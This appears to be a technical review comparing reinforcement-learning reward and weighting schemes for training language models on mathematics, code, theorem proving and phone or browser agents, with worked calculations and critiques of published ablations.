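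The 32B model did not benefit on code, where the differences are within measurement error. On mathematics, its pass@1 fell by 17 points on one test and 19 on the other. Even with 30 problems per test, these drops are too large to dismiss as sampling error, which Decugis and colleagues put at about five points. They don't explain the drops. The 7B model had no comparable drop, although its pass@100 on the AIME also fell by about three points, when focusing on hard problems should raise it.

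In the last column, the asymmetric masses convert to a weight of (1 − p)² + p² on improvements in solve rate. This is 0.82 at solve rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.5 in the middle. Hard and easy prompts therefore count equally, and these weights are in nearly the same proportions as those of standard GRPO. On the 32B model, this weighting produced the best AIME pass@1 by a wide margin. For that model, how an algorithm divides weight between successes and failures seems to matter at least as much as how hard the problems are.

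### Why a moderate focus might be best

Decugis and colleagues explain the optimum as a balance between how much a prompt can teach and how noisy its update is.

The noise is easiest to calculate. An update depends on the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. In a group of size G, the first average uses about Gp rollouts and the second about G(1 − p), so the variance of the difference is proportional to

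1/(Gp) + 1/(G(1 − p)) = 1/(G·p(1 − p))

It is 2.8 times as large at a solve rate of 0.1 as at 0.5. A hard prompt's update is noisy because it depends on one or two lucky successes.

The weight adds its own noise because the algorithm computes it from the group's solve rate, not the prompt's true solve rate. For a prompt with a true solve rate of 0.5 and groups of 16, the typical error in the weight is about 50% at α = 3. At α = 1 the error is close to zero, because the weight curve peaks at a solve rate of 0.5 and is flat there.

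Unequal weights also reduce the number of prompts that effectively contribute to a step. The standard measure, Kish's effective sample size, is

N_eff = M × (average weight)² / (average squared weight)

for M prompts. Take 100 prompts, half with a solve rate of 0.1 and half with 0.9. At α = 1 all of them have the same mass and N_eff is 100. At α = 3 the hard half has 81 times the mass of the easy half, and N_eff drops to 51. The step is then about as noisy as if the easy prompts had not been in the batch.

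The best mass for a prompt depends on both these drawbacks and the prompt's signal, meaning how much a noise-free update on it would improve the policy. If all prompts had the same signal, the best mass would be proportional to p(1 − p), which is α = 1. A steeper curve is better only if hard prompts have more signal. For α = 3 to be best, a prompt with solve rate p must have (2(1 − p))² times the signal of a prompt solved half the time, which is 1.4 times at a solve rate of 0.4, 2.25 times at 0.25 and 3.2 times at 0.1.

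On this account, the 7B model had much to learn from hard problems, while the 32B model had little. As training continues, fewer problems remain hard, N_eff under a steep weight shrinks, and the best weighting gradually shifts back toward problems of medium difficulty.

The reasoning is plausible, but Decugis and colleagues never measured the signal. They inferred it from which α performed best, so the results cannot also count as evidence for the explanation. Their worked example suggests that the signal would have to be very uneven. If it decays exponentially with the solve rate, an optimum near α = 2 implies that the hardest prompts provide about seven times as much signal as the easiest. A gentler decay gives a best α between 1.05 and 1.25 for groups of 8 to 16, which barely favors hard prompts. Their formulas for the total quality of an update also differ in whether they square the signal,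 so the account is more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for computing α.

### FADE, a weight that changes during training

If the best focus changes during training, a fixed α will be wrong for part of the run. Decugis and colleagues therefore built Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE), a scheduler with two controls.

One control sets the focus on difficulty from the average solve rate p̂ across training:

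α = 3(1 − p̂) / (2p̂), kept between 1 and 3

While the policy solves less than a third of its problems, α stays at 3. It falls to 1.5 at a solve rate of 0.5 and to 1, the plain weighting, at 0.6.

The other control, δ, divides the advantages of wrong rollouts:

δ = 1 + H − H*, kept between 0.3 and 1

Here H is the policy's current entropy and H* is a target, which worked best at half the starting entropy. Above the target, δ is 1 and nothing changes. If entropy falls 0.4 below it, δ is 0.6 and the push away from wrong answers becomes 1.7 times as strong. The stronger push slows the loss of entropy and speeds up learning for a while, but using it from the start is counterproductive. The 7B runs that always favoured failures improved quickly and then stalled. Most of the change in their parameters ended up in the output layer, nearly all along a single direction that mainly suppressed tokens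 unrelated to code.

FADE had the best LiveCodeBench v6 scores at both model sizes. The 7B model reached 40.7% with one attempt and 68.2% with a hundred, and the 32B model reached 63.1% and 85.3%. FADE's lead over the best fixed weighting is under half a point with one attempt and about two points with a hundred. On the two years of AIME problems, the 32B model scored 64.6% and 52.7% with a version of FADE. Those scores are more than six points above the plain weighting's but trail the fixed asymmetric weighting's by about the same amount.

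Decugis and colleagues also report that, on the 7B model, FADE reached its peak 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting. They are comparing it with α = 2, which needed 50,000 steps on the older LiveCodeBench, while FADE needed 30,000. The asymmetric weighting reached the same 56.1% in 20,000 steps.

Both controls appear to contribute. Without δ, entropy collapsed, and without the changing α, the model lost diversity. Replacing both with a preset schedule also lowered success over many attempts, which Decugis and colleagues take as evidence that the controls must adapt to the training run. But the preset schedule is a poor test of whether changing α helps, because it lowers α only from 2.0 to 1.92. They fitted the schedule to the values FADE had produced on the 7B model. If the fit is accurate, FADE's own α barely changed in that run, and most of its advantage over a fixed α = 2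 must have come from δ.

### Reconciling "hard" with "medium"

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 and the sweep's α = 2 both put the largest gradient mass at a solve rate of one third, but one team describes this as down-weighting easy prompts and the other as focusing on hard ones. That solve rate is also within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that worked best on code. Setting γ = 2, which moves the peak to 0.17, lowered pass@1 in seven of nine pairings. The two sets of experiments therefore agree fairly well that favoring hard prompts slightly is safer than favoring them strongly. Liao and colleagues disagree more substantively, because they want more mass on prompts that the policy already solves more than half the time.

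The advice about timing also conflicts less than it seems. FADE moves from hard problems toward medium ones, whereas Zhang and Zuo moved their 14B model to harder problems in later stages and saw further gains. But FADE works on a fixed set of problems, which become easier for the policy as it learns, while Zhang and Zuo changed the set, keeping only problems with a solve rate of at most 75% and adding new difficult ones. Both approaches avoid using updates on prompts from which the policy can learn little because it already solves them or almost never does.

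The failure at 32 billion parameters is harder to explain. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems. Zhang and Zuo observed something closer to the opposite. Reinforcement learning improved their 7B model mainly on easier questions, and a 14B model without that training still did better on questions that require checking many cases. Besides being larger, the 32B model in the sweep came from a different developer than the other model, wrote much longer answers and was trained on data without the easy problems. If giving hard problems more weight helps mainly by reducing the influence of easy prompts, it would do little except add noise once those prompts had been removed. That would explain the flat results on code, but not the collapse on mathematics.

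Researchers could separate these explanations by training several sizes of one model family on problems with the same spread of starting solve rates, with and without the easy ones. They would tune the learning rate for each weighting, because a lower learning rate alone can produce much of the same effect, and repeat each run to show how much scores vary by chance. They would also measure the signal from each band of solve rates directly, by updating a copy of the policy on prompts from that band alone and recording how much it improves on held-out problems.

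## Does rewarding rare correct answers help?

A difficulty weight is the same for every correct answer to a prompt, however often the policy writes it. Response-level weights give more credit to correct answers that the policy seldom writes. In most experiments, they raise success over many attempts by a few points and leave pass@1 about the same or slightly lower. It is less clear that they beat simpler measures such as a KL penalty. Several of them also define "rare" by an answer's exact wording rather than its method.

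### The unlikeliness reward

He and colleagues found that GRPO almost never made the least probable correct proofs more likely, so they took some of the reward away from the probable ones. They rank all the rollouts in a group, right and wrong, by their probability under the current policy, with rank 0 for the most probable. The reward is then

rᵢ = Rᵢ × (1 − β(G − rankᵢ)/G)

where Rᵢ is the verifier's 0 or 1, G is the group size, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which they fixed at 0.25. Wrong proofs still earn 0.

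In a group of eight proofs where only the most probable and the least probable are correct, the most probable has rank 0 and earns 1 − 0.25 × 8/8 = 0.75, while the least probable has rank 7 and earns 1 − 0.25 × 1/8, about 0.97. The mean reward is 0.215 and the standard deviation is 0.376, so their advantages are 1.42 and 2.00, whereas both would be 1.73 without the penalty. The wrong proofs' advantage only changes from −0.58 to −0.57, so the penalty mainly moves credit from the more probable correct proof to the less probable one. It moves less credit when the correct proofs are closer in rank. If they hold the middle two places, their advantages are 1.69 and 1.77.

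When all eight proofs in a group are correct, plain GRPO makes no update, but the penalty makes their rewards unequal, from 0.75 to 0.97. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which spreads the advantages from −1.53 to +1.53 however small β is. The update would push the policy away from its most probable correct proof about as hard as it normally pushes toward a correct one. He and colleagues therefore skip every group whose advantages were all zero before the penalty.

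With this rule, training can make a correct proof less likely when nearly every proof in its group succeeds, although they say that correctness still determines whether each proof becomes more or less likely. For example, if 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the failure is the least probable, the most probable proof gets an advantage of −0.54 despite being correct.

### Results in theorem proving

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems the policy proved in at least one of 32 attempts in each of He and colleagues' runs. Each run went through the theorems once, so the policy had never seen a theorem before its 32 attempts at it.

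| Training | Passes over each batch | KL multiplier | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The full recipe proved 205 more theorems than default GRPO. Random sampling of attempts gives a standard error of at most about 50 theorems for the difference between two runs, so this gain is too large to be sampling noise, but the gaps among the last four rows could be noise. On 200 held-out theorems, the reward substantially raised the success rate with many attempts per theorem, up to 512, but slightly lowered it with one or two.

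The runs with the unlikeliness reward also had a KL penalty five times as strong as the default. In a control run, He and colleagues changed only the penalty. The stronger penalty stopped success over many attempts from deteriorating but did not raise it much above the untrained model's, and rare proofs still seldom became more likely. The penalty therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. But no run combined the unlikeliness reward with the default penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what the reward achieves without the stronger penalty.

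Extra passes over each batch worked nearly as well as the reward. They didn't remove the bias toward common proofs, but they strengthened the updates overall, so rare proofs gained probability too. With the reward and two passes, rare correct proofs became more likely to gain probability than common ones. The number of distinct proofs per training step fell at first and then recovered in this run, but fell throughout in the others.

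Writing and checking the proofs for a batch takes about 120 seconds, and each pass adds about 70, so a second pass makes a training step 37% longer. A third pass brought no further gain, and a fourth made training unstable. The reward requires only the probabilities of rollouts the policy has already written, so He and colleagues prefer it.

They then used the full recipe to train a model on 11,000 theorems from a harder set and compared that model with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which its developers had trained from the same starting model.

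| Model | miniF2F, 32 attempts (%) | miniF2F, 128 attempts (%) | Held-out theorems, 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 | 49.2 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 49.2 | 51.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 48.8 | 50.6 | 88.8 |

The two trained models score nearly the same on miniF2F, a standard benchmark for theorem provers. This shows that an open recipe can match DeepSeek's model, but it is not evidence for the unlikeliness reward, since DeepSeek's developers used GRPO without it. They also trained on different theorems, which they have not released, so the comparison can't show whether the reward helps or hurts.

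### Spreading probability evenly

The unlikeliness reward corrects a bias but does not specify how the policy should divide its probability among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the policy should give every correct answer the same probability. The usual objective gives the same score of 1 to a policy that always writes one correct answer and a policy that alternates among ten.

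Lochab and colleagues trained a small simulated policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. In all five GRPO runs, one correct output took over, but random sampling determined which one, and it was not always the same. An output that happens to appear more often in a batch gets a larger total update, which makes it appear more often in the next batch. Adding an entropy bonus kept the three correct outputs in balance but also moved probability to wrong outputs.

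Their method, UCPO, maximises

log p − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

where p is the solve rate, q is the policy's distribution over the correct answers alone, u is the uniform distribution over the same answers, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, it computes GRPO's advantage A⁺ for a correct answer and redistributes it among the n correct answers in the group:

Aᵢ = n × A⁺ × wᵢ, with wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/qᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/qⱼ)

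Here qᵢ is the answer's share of the total probability of the sampled correct answers. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the value used in training, the weights are 0.42 and 0.58 and the advantages are 1.45 and 2.01, almost the same as in the unlikeliness example. The advantages of the correct answers always add up to the same total as in GRPO, so UCPO doesn't change the balance between successes and failures or between prompts. UCPO also doesn't need a special rule for groups in which every answer is correct, because A⁺ is zero for those groups.

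The table shows Lochab and colleagues' average pass@1 / pass@64 scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The first two models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Entropy-based bonus (%) | F-GRPO (%) | UCPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 40.1 / 75.5 | 39.1 / 77.4 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
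| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the best pass@64 on all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO. Pass@1 was almost unchanged on the two larger models but fell by two points on the smallest. The largest gain, from 43% to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four problems out of 30. The two distilled models had to finish within 3,072 tokens, and Zhang and Zuo's distilled model averaged more than 5,000 on AIME problems, so some of the differences may reflect which answers finished within the limit. The comparison leaves out the models before UCPO or GRPO training, so it can't show whether UCPO increased coverage or only reduced it less than GRPO did.

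The method adds almost no computation, since it reuses probabilities that training computes anyway. Its weakness is that the weights use the probability of one exact text, while an answer in the theory stands for a whole family of solutions with the same reasoning. If two solutions of 1,000 tokens differ by 0.01 in average log-probability per token, one is 22,000 times as likely as the other. Unless the code adjusts for this, the 1/q term gives almost all its weight to the least likely text. With five correct answers, that text gets 1.8 times GRPO's advantage and the other four each get 0.8 times.

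Length also makes the target odd. A policy that gave every correct text the same probability would mostly write long, rambling ones, because far more long texts than short ones end in the right answer. A τ of 0.2 and a short training run keep the policy well away from that extreme. The unlikeliness reward has a milder version of this problem. It uses ranks, which limit the effect of extreme probabilities, but longer proofs still tend to rank as rarer.

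### Rarity by strategy

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, define rarity by meaning. Two solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that both use the quadratic formula count as the same strategy even if one shows more steps, while factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) counts as another. A larger language model, the judge, reads all eight rollouts for a problem and sorts them into groups by their overall approach. The advantage becomes

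Aᵢ = (GRPO's advantage) / fᵢ^α

where fᵢ is the number of rollouts that share rollout i's strategy and α, between 0 and 1, controls the strength.

Suppose again that two of eight rollouts are correct. One shares its strategy with five wrong rollouts, and the other uses a strategy that no other rollout uses. With α = 1, the common correct answer's advantage drops from 1.73 to 0.29, while the rare one's stays at 1.73. This favors the rare answer much more strongly than the unlikeliness reward does.

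The formula also divides the advantages of wrong answers. In the same example, the five wrong answers with the common strategy get −0.10 each, but a wrong answer with a unique strategy gets the full −0.58, which is six times the penalty. On hard problems, where most unusual attempts fail, this could discourage the exploration that the method is supposed to protect. The unlikeliness reward and UCPO avoid this problem by reweighting only correct answers.

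Dividing by f also shrinks the update when the rollouts resemble each other. If all eight use one strategy, setting α = 1 cuts every advantage to an eighth of its size. As with F-GRPO, some of the benefit could come from smaller updates on prompts where the policy already uses mostly one strategy, and Hu and colleagues did not test a lower learning rate.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, physics and medical problems and summarised the results by AUC@K, roughly the average of pass@k from k = 1 to K. Each cell gives AUC@64 / AUC@256.

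| Test | Before training | GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 / 0.302 | 0.116 / 0.273 | 0.160 / 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 / 0.291 | 0.112 / 0.273 | 0.138 / 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.212 / 0.322 | 0.228 / 0.304 | 0.236 / 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.555 / 0.682 | 0.560 / 0.686 | 0.564 / 0.690 |

The method beat GRPO in every comparison, by up to 0.06 on the AIME and by 0.004 on the medical cases. It also beat the model before training, except at K = 256 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, where they tied. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.217 on that exam at K = 64, compared with 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for a method that restricts updates to high-entropy tokens. These margins are small and have no error estimates.

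This method uses the most compute of the three because of the judge. Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. For Qwen3-8B, whose solutions can run to 20,480 tokens, the judge may have to read more than 160,000 tokens per problem, and two further model calls turn its output into a list of labels. The judge can also sort solutions wrongly, treating a common solution as rare or grouping a new idea with familiar ones.

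### Measuring the diversity of strategies

Pass@k measures only whether at least one of a model's k answers is correct, so it cannot confirm that the model has kept several ways of solving a problem. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, measure strategies directly. They train models to turn questions into SQL database queries, whose structure a program can parse and describe. For example, a query that joins two tables has a different strategy from one that filters through a nested query.

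Their main measure, U@k, is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples:

U@k = Σ [1 − C(n − cₛ, k) / C(n, k)]

The sum runs over strategies, n is the number of samples, and cₛ is the number of correct samples that use strategy s. Suppose that, of eight samples, four are correct using one strategy and one is correct using another. Then U@4 is 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49. Pass@4 is 1, and it would still be 1 if all five correct samples used the same strategy.

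A second measure, effective diversity, scores every pair of samples by how much their structures differ, or 0 if either is wrong, so a model cannot raise it by writing varied wrong answers. The third, strategy retention, is the share of the untrained model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces.

Moussa and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions and drew 128 samples for each test question. Before training, the model's pass@128 was 73.6%.

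| Training | pass@128 (%) | U@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8 | 9.1 |

MaxRL and EliteReplay differed by one point on pass@128, but EliteReplay produced nearly 50% more strategies. It retained 62% of the untrained model's strategies, compared with 34% to 39% for GRPO, MaxRL and two other methods. The difference matters on questions with two valid readings, where 128 samples covered both 27.0% of the time with EliteReplay and 4.2% with GRPO. The untrained model did best, at 37.0%.

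EliteReplay trains on stored correct solutions instead of weighting rewards. Before training, it uses the untrained model to search for varied correct solutions and stores at most one of each kind. During training, it adds a small loss that teaches the policy to reproduce them. This addresses a limit of all response-level weights, which can only act on rare answers that appear in the group. Imitating the stored solutions first and then running plain GRPO gave a U@128 of only 3.0, so the rare solutions had to stay in the training data throughout.

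SetPO, another method in the test, is closer to uniqueness-aware training because it gives a bonus to rollouts that make their group more varied in meaning. Its pass@128 was only 68% to 69%, about the same as GRPO's. This result comes from a single model and task, but it suggests that rewarding semantic variety within a group does not necessarily preserve coverage.

Mathematical solutions are harder for a program to parse, so researchers have used several substitutes. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. UCPO raised the average share from 0.182 to 0.215, while an entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154. However, new equations can come from rearranged algebra as well as from a new idea.

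Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked how many of the methods appeared among 32 model answers. The uniqueness-aware model covered more methods than the model before training on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one of the four, a geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the model before training found two. The comparison did not include a GRPO-trained model, so part of the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

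Plyusov and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate how much the strategies differed within sets of eight correct solutions. F-GRPO's solutions were rated more varied than GRPO's on all four benchmarks they tested this way. F-GRPO gives every correct answer to a prompt the same weight, so a method can apparently preserve varied strategies without identifying which answers are rare.

### Comparing the methods on one model

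Plyusov and colleagues compared the unlikeliness reward with their own method and several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, using eight rollouts per prompt. The alternatives included DARO and differential smoothing. DARO rebalances the loss between prompts of different difficulty as training proceeds. Differential smoothing is based on the finding that training exaggerates the starting model's preferences among correct answers. It adjusts rewards for both correct and wrong answers, using the log-probability of the whole response.

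| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | Other tests, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 / 69.1 | 18.1 / 61.7 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
| DARO | 37.3 / 69.4 | 18.8 / 63.3 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8 / 69.5 | 18.7 / 59.9 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 / 70.3 | 19.2 / 63.3 |
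| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 / 73.8 | 17.9 / 68.3 |

Every alternative raised mathematics pass@256 by at least five points over plain GRPO, while pass@1 varied by no more than 1.5 points. The unlikeliness reward matched a lower learning rate on mathematics pass@256 but had a slightly lower pass@1. Outside mathematics, its pass@256 was 3.8 points higher.

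A KL penalty with a multiplier of only 0.001 beat the unlikeliness reward by 2.9 points on pass@256 in mathematics, although it requires running a reference model during training. This seems to contradict He and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty alone was not enough, but the setups may have differed. Their best recipe for theorem proving combined the reward with a strong KL penalty and two passes over each batch. The standard setup in this comparison has no KL penalty and makes one pass, so if the unlikeliness run followed it, the reward was tested without those two changes. The tasks also differ, since theorem proving has a stricter verifier.

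Among the trained models, differential smoothing had the best pass@256 in both columns. It scored 3.5 points higher than F-GRPO on mathematics pass@256 and 0.9 points lower on pass@1. Only differential smoothing and the KL penalty ended with better mathematics coverage than the untrained model.

Each team's method tends to look best in its own experiments. F-GRPO raised pass@1 by 1.3 points over GRPO in Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it by 0.7 to 2.7 points in all three of Lochab and colleagues' comparisons. The tuning may also affect the ranking, because Plyusov and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty based on pass@1. Tuning for success over many attempts instead could change the order at pass@256.

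## Does weighting rare actions and task types help?

Little direct evidence shows that giving rare actions more weight helps. Most weights researchers have tested on screen-operating agents depend on how hard an example is, and these raised accuracy by up to about three percentage points. A weight for rare subjects had no consistent effect on its own.

### How a policy can neglect rare actions

In the phone datasets GUI-Odyssey and CAGUI, about seven steps in ten are taps and about one in eight is typing. Other environments have a different mix. *RISK* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trained a browser agent to investigate merchants, products and websites for signs of fraud. Its data contain 13 kinds of action, and 28% of the actions declare the task finished, 26% are Google searches and 24% are clicks. Typing is rarer in such data partly because a Google search counts as one action, whereas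 a phone agent has to tap the search box and then type.

Suppose 80% of the steps in a dataset are clicks, 15% are scrolls and 5% are typing. A policy that gets 95% of the clicks right, 60% of the scrolls and none of the typing still gets 85% of all steps right. If typing steps were spread at random, about 30% of seven-step tasks would include at least one, and the policy would fail all of those tasks.

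Fixing this would raise the average reward only slightly. Raising the policy's success at typing from zero to 60% would add 3.0 points to step accuracy, less than the 3.2 points gained by raising its success at clicking from 95% to 99%. As the two-context example showed, frequency alone can also make a policy favour the common action where that action is wrong.

### Inverse-frequency weights

The simplest correction divides each step's weight by the frequency of its action type. In this example, the raw weights are 1/0.80 = 1.25 for clicks, 1/0.15 = 6.67 for scrolls and 1/0.05 = 20 for typing. The table shows these weights rescaled to an average of 1, along with a version that caps each weight at four times the weight of a click and a version that uses a logarithm. The last column gives Kish's effective sample size for a batch of 100 steps.

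| Weighting | Click | Scroll | Typing | Share of total weight (click / scroll / typing) | Effective steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% / 15% / 5% | 100 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.42 | 2.22 | 6.67 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 32 |
| Inverse frequency, capped | 0.63 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50% / 37.5% / 12.5% | 64 |
| log(1 + 1/frequency) | 0.73 | 1.84 | 2.75 | 59% / 28% / 14% | 76 |

Without a cap, the five typing steps in the batch carry a third of the total weight, so one odd screen among them can noticeably change the update. With the cap, they carry only an eighth, but the effective sample size doubles. In GRPO, the weights, capped or not, have to multiply the advantage or the loss, because a factor on the whole reward would cancel when rewards are normalized within each group.

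### The action required and the action chosen

Weighting rewards by the action the model chose can change which action is best, but weighting them by the action the task required does not. The two methods give the same rewards if exactly one type of action is correct and wrong answers earn nothing, because a rollout then earns a reward only when the chosen action matches the required one. They differ when several types of action would work.

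Leung and colleagues describe such a case in AndroidControl, a benchmark of recorded phone tasks. The task is to look for a venison goulash recipe. The recorded action is to type the text, but tapping the search bar first is equally valid. Their corrected version of the benchmark accepts both actions.

Suppose tapping works 95% of the time at this step, and typing straight away works 60% of the time. If each action is weighted by its inverse frequency, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.40 for tapping and 0.60 × 6.67 = 4.0 for typing, so training favors typing. Typing would have the higher average reward at any success rate above 6%, or above 24% with the cap.

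Some training setups score only the end of a task, so they have no recorded action to compare with the agent's. Any weight based on action type must then depend on the action the agent took, which means the agent can earn more reward by choosing a rarer action, such as typing when a tap would work. A rare action that succeeds by luck also gets the larger weight.

Weights based on the required action can also cause mistakes when the policy is unsure. Suppose it can't tell apart a set of screens, 10% of which require typing and the rest a click. Without weights, always clicking is best. With full inverse-frequency weights, always typing gets an average reward of 0.10 × 6.67 = 0.67 per screen, compared with 0.90 × 0.42 = 0.38 for always clicking, so the policy would learn to type on every screen, which is wrong for 90% of them. Typing is the better guess when more than 6% of the screens require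 it under full weights, or more than 20% with the cap.

### Sampling by action type

Leung and colleagues trained Magma-R1, a phone agent with 3 billion parameters, on a preset mix of action types that contained more typing and scrolling than the original data. Drawing rare actions more often has the drawback of repeating the same few screens. If 5% of Magma-R1's 2,400 training examples were typing steps, there would be 120 of them, and giving typing a third of the draws would mean using each one nearly seven times per pass through the data.

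On the hard tasks in the corrected benchmark, Magma-R1 chose the right type of action 84.2% of the time and had a success rate of 75.3%. InfiGUI-R1, a model of the same size trained on 31,000 uncorrected examples, scored 78.5% and 70.7%. On the original benchmark, Magma-R1 chose the right type slightly more often (78.2% against 77.0%) but had a lower success rate (57.6% against 59.0%).

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the sampling. Magma-R1 also learned from corrected examples, and its reward gave partial credit for clicks that landed near the target. Leung and colleagues report no run without the balanced batches. They also give only overall action-type accuracy, so it isn't clear whether typing and scrolling improved.

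The errors they found in AndroidControl are another reason for caution. In one case, the screen already showed the search results the task asked for, but the recorded action was a left swipe. Errors like this matter more for rare actions. In the 80/15/5 mix, if annotators mislabelled just 1% of the clicks as typing, 14% of the steps labelled as typing would be wrong, and a higher weight on typing would increase the effect of those errors.

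### Weighting screen tasks by difficulty

Other teams weight examples by difficulty, which corrects for rarity only if the rare actions are also hard. Two of these teams work on grounding, the task of finding the screen element that an instruction refers to.

*GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the target as a measure of difficulty. It rescales the inverse of each target's size so that the weights run from 0.5 for the largest target in the data to 1.5 for the smallest. Most targets can end up near the bottom of that range. For example, if target sizes run from 1% to 50% of the screen, measured by width plus height, a target at 5% gets a weight of 0.68.

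In the GUI-G1 paper's test with 900 training examples, plain GRPO scored 82.3% on ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark that covers phones, desktops and web pages. Removing GRPO's division by response length raised the score to 83.2%, and the run with the difficulty weight scored 83.3%. The paper doesn't say whether the weighted run also included that change. If it did, the weight added 0.1 points, and if not, it added 1.0. The final GUI-G1 model reached 90.3%, but it was trained on 17,000 examples with a different reward.

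Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, report a cleaner ablation. Their 3-billion-parameter model can zoom in on part of the screen up to twice before it clicks. To measure difficulty, they had the untrained model attempt each example eight times and kept those with both hits and misses. The failure rate makes up 40% of the difficulty score and the target's size 25%. The rest reflects how far the clicks missed, how widely they scattered and how often the output was unreadable. They then ranked the examples on each platform from q = 0 (easiest) to q = 1 (hardest) and multiplied each example's loss by

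α = 1 + 0.4(q − 0.5), kept between 0.9 and 1.25

The multiplier never exceeds 1.2, so the upper limit has no effect, and the hardest example counts only a third more than the easiest.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark with small targets in professional software, the model scored 46.4% with the multiplier and 43.7% without it, using the same training examples. But the paper's text gives the relative drop as 4.8%, which implies a score of 45.9% with the multiplier. The relative drops for four other ablations are also consistent with 45.9%, so the multiplier's gain is either 2.7 or 2.2 points.

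That is a large gain for such a mild weight, but it may well be real. When Li, Hao and colleagues retrained the model with different reward coefficients, its score changed by at most 0.7 points. However, they chose the zoom settings by testing the full model on ScreenSpot-Pro, which gave it some advantage over the unweighted version.

The multiplier doesn't correct for rarity. Because the ranking is separate for each platform, the 180 macOS examples get about the same average weight as the 2,262 web examples. Li, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect class balance when selecting data.

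### Graded levels and action complexity

Chen, Tao and colleagues graded the difficulty of their browser tasks by having a larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, answer each question five times. A question was easy if all five answers were correct, difficult if none were, and moderate otherwise. They multiplied the GRPO objective by 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 according to this difficulty level, so the weight does not cancel.

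In their ablation, adding the level weight raised single-step accuracy from 85.9% to 86.6% and whole-task success from 78.1% to 79.6%. The benchmark has 802 single-step examples and 320 whole tasks, so the gains are about six more correct steps and five more completed tasks.

Another weight in the same ablation gives a rough idea of the noise. It multiplies the reward for a correct action by a factor that rises from about 0.7 at the start of a task to 1.0 at the end. All eight rollouts for a step get the same factor, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it whenever all eight are correctly formatted. Scores still rose by 0.6 and 1.2 points when the team added this weight, nearly as much as with the level weight.

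The team's comparison of different level weights is stronger evidence. The table orders the runs by how much a difficult question counts relative to an easy one.

| Weights (easy, moderate, difficult) | Difficult relative to easy | Single steps (%) | Whole tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 86.7 | 79.6 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.2 | 88.3 | 82.8 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.25 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
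| 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 2.5 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 3 | 86.6 | 80.5 |

All three mild weightings beat no weighting, and the steep ones lose most of the gain. The paper describes weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 as too flat, but in relative terms they are one of the steepest settings. The best setting gained 1.6 points on single steps and 3.2 on whole tasks, although the team chose it using the same benchmark. The paper reports the whole-task gain as 4.8 points, but that is the lead over a different way of grading difficulty.

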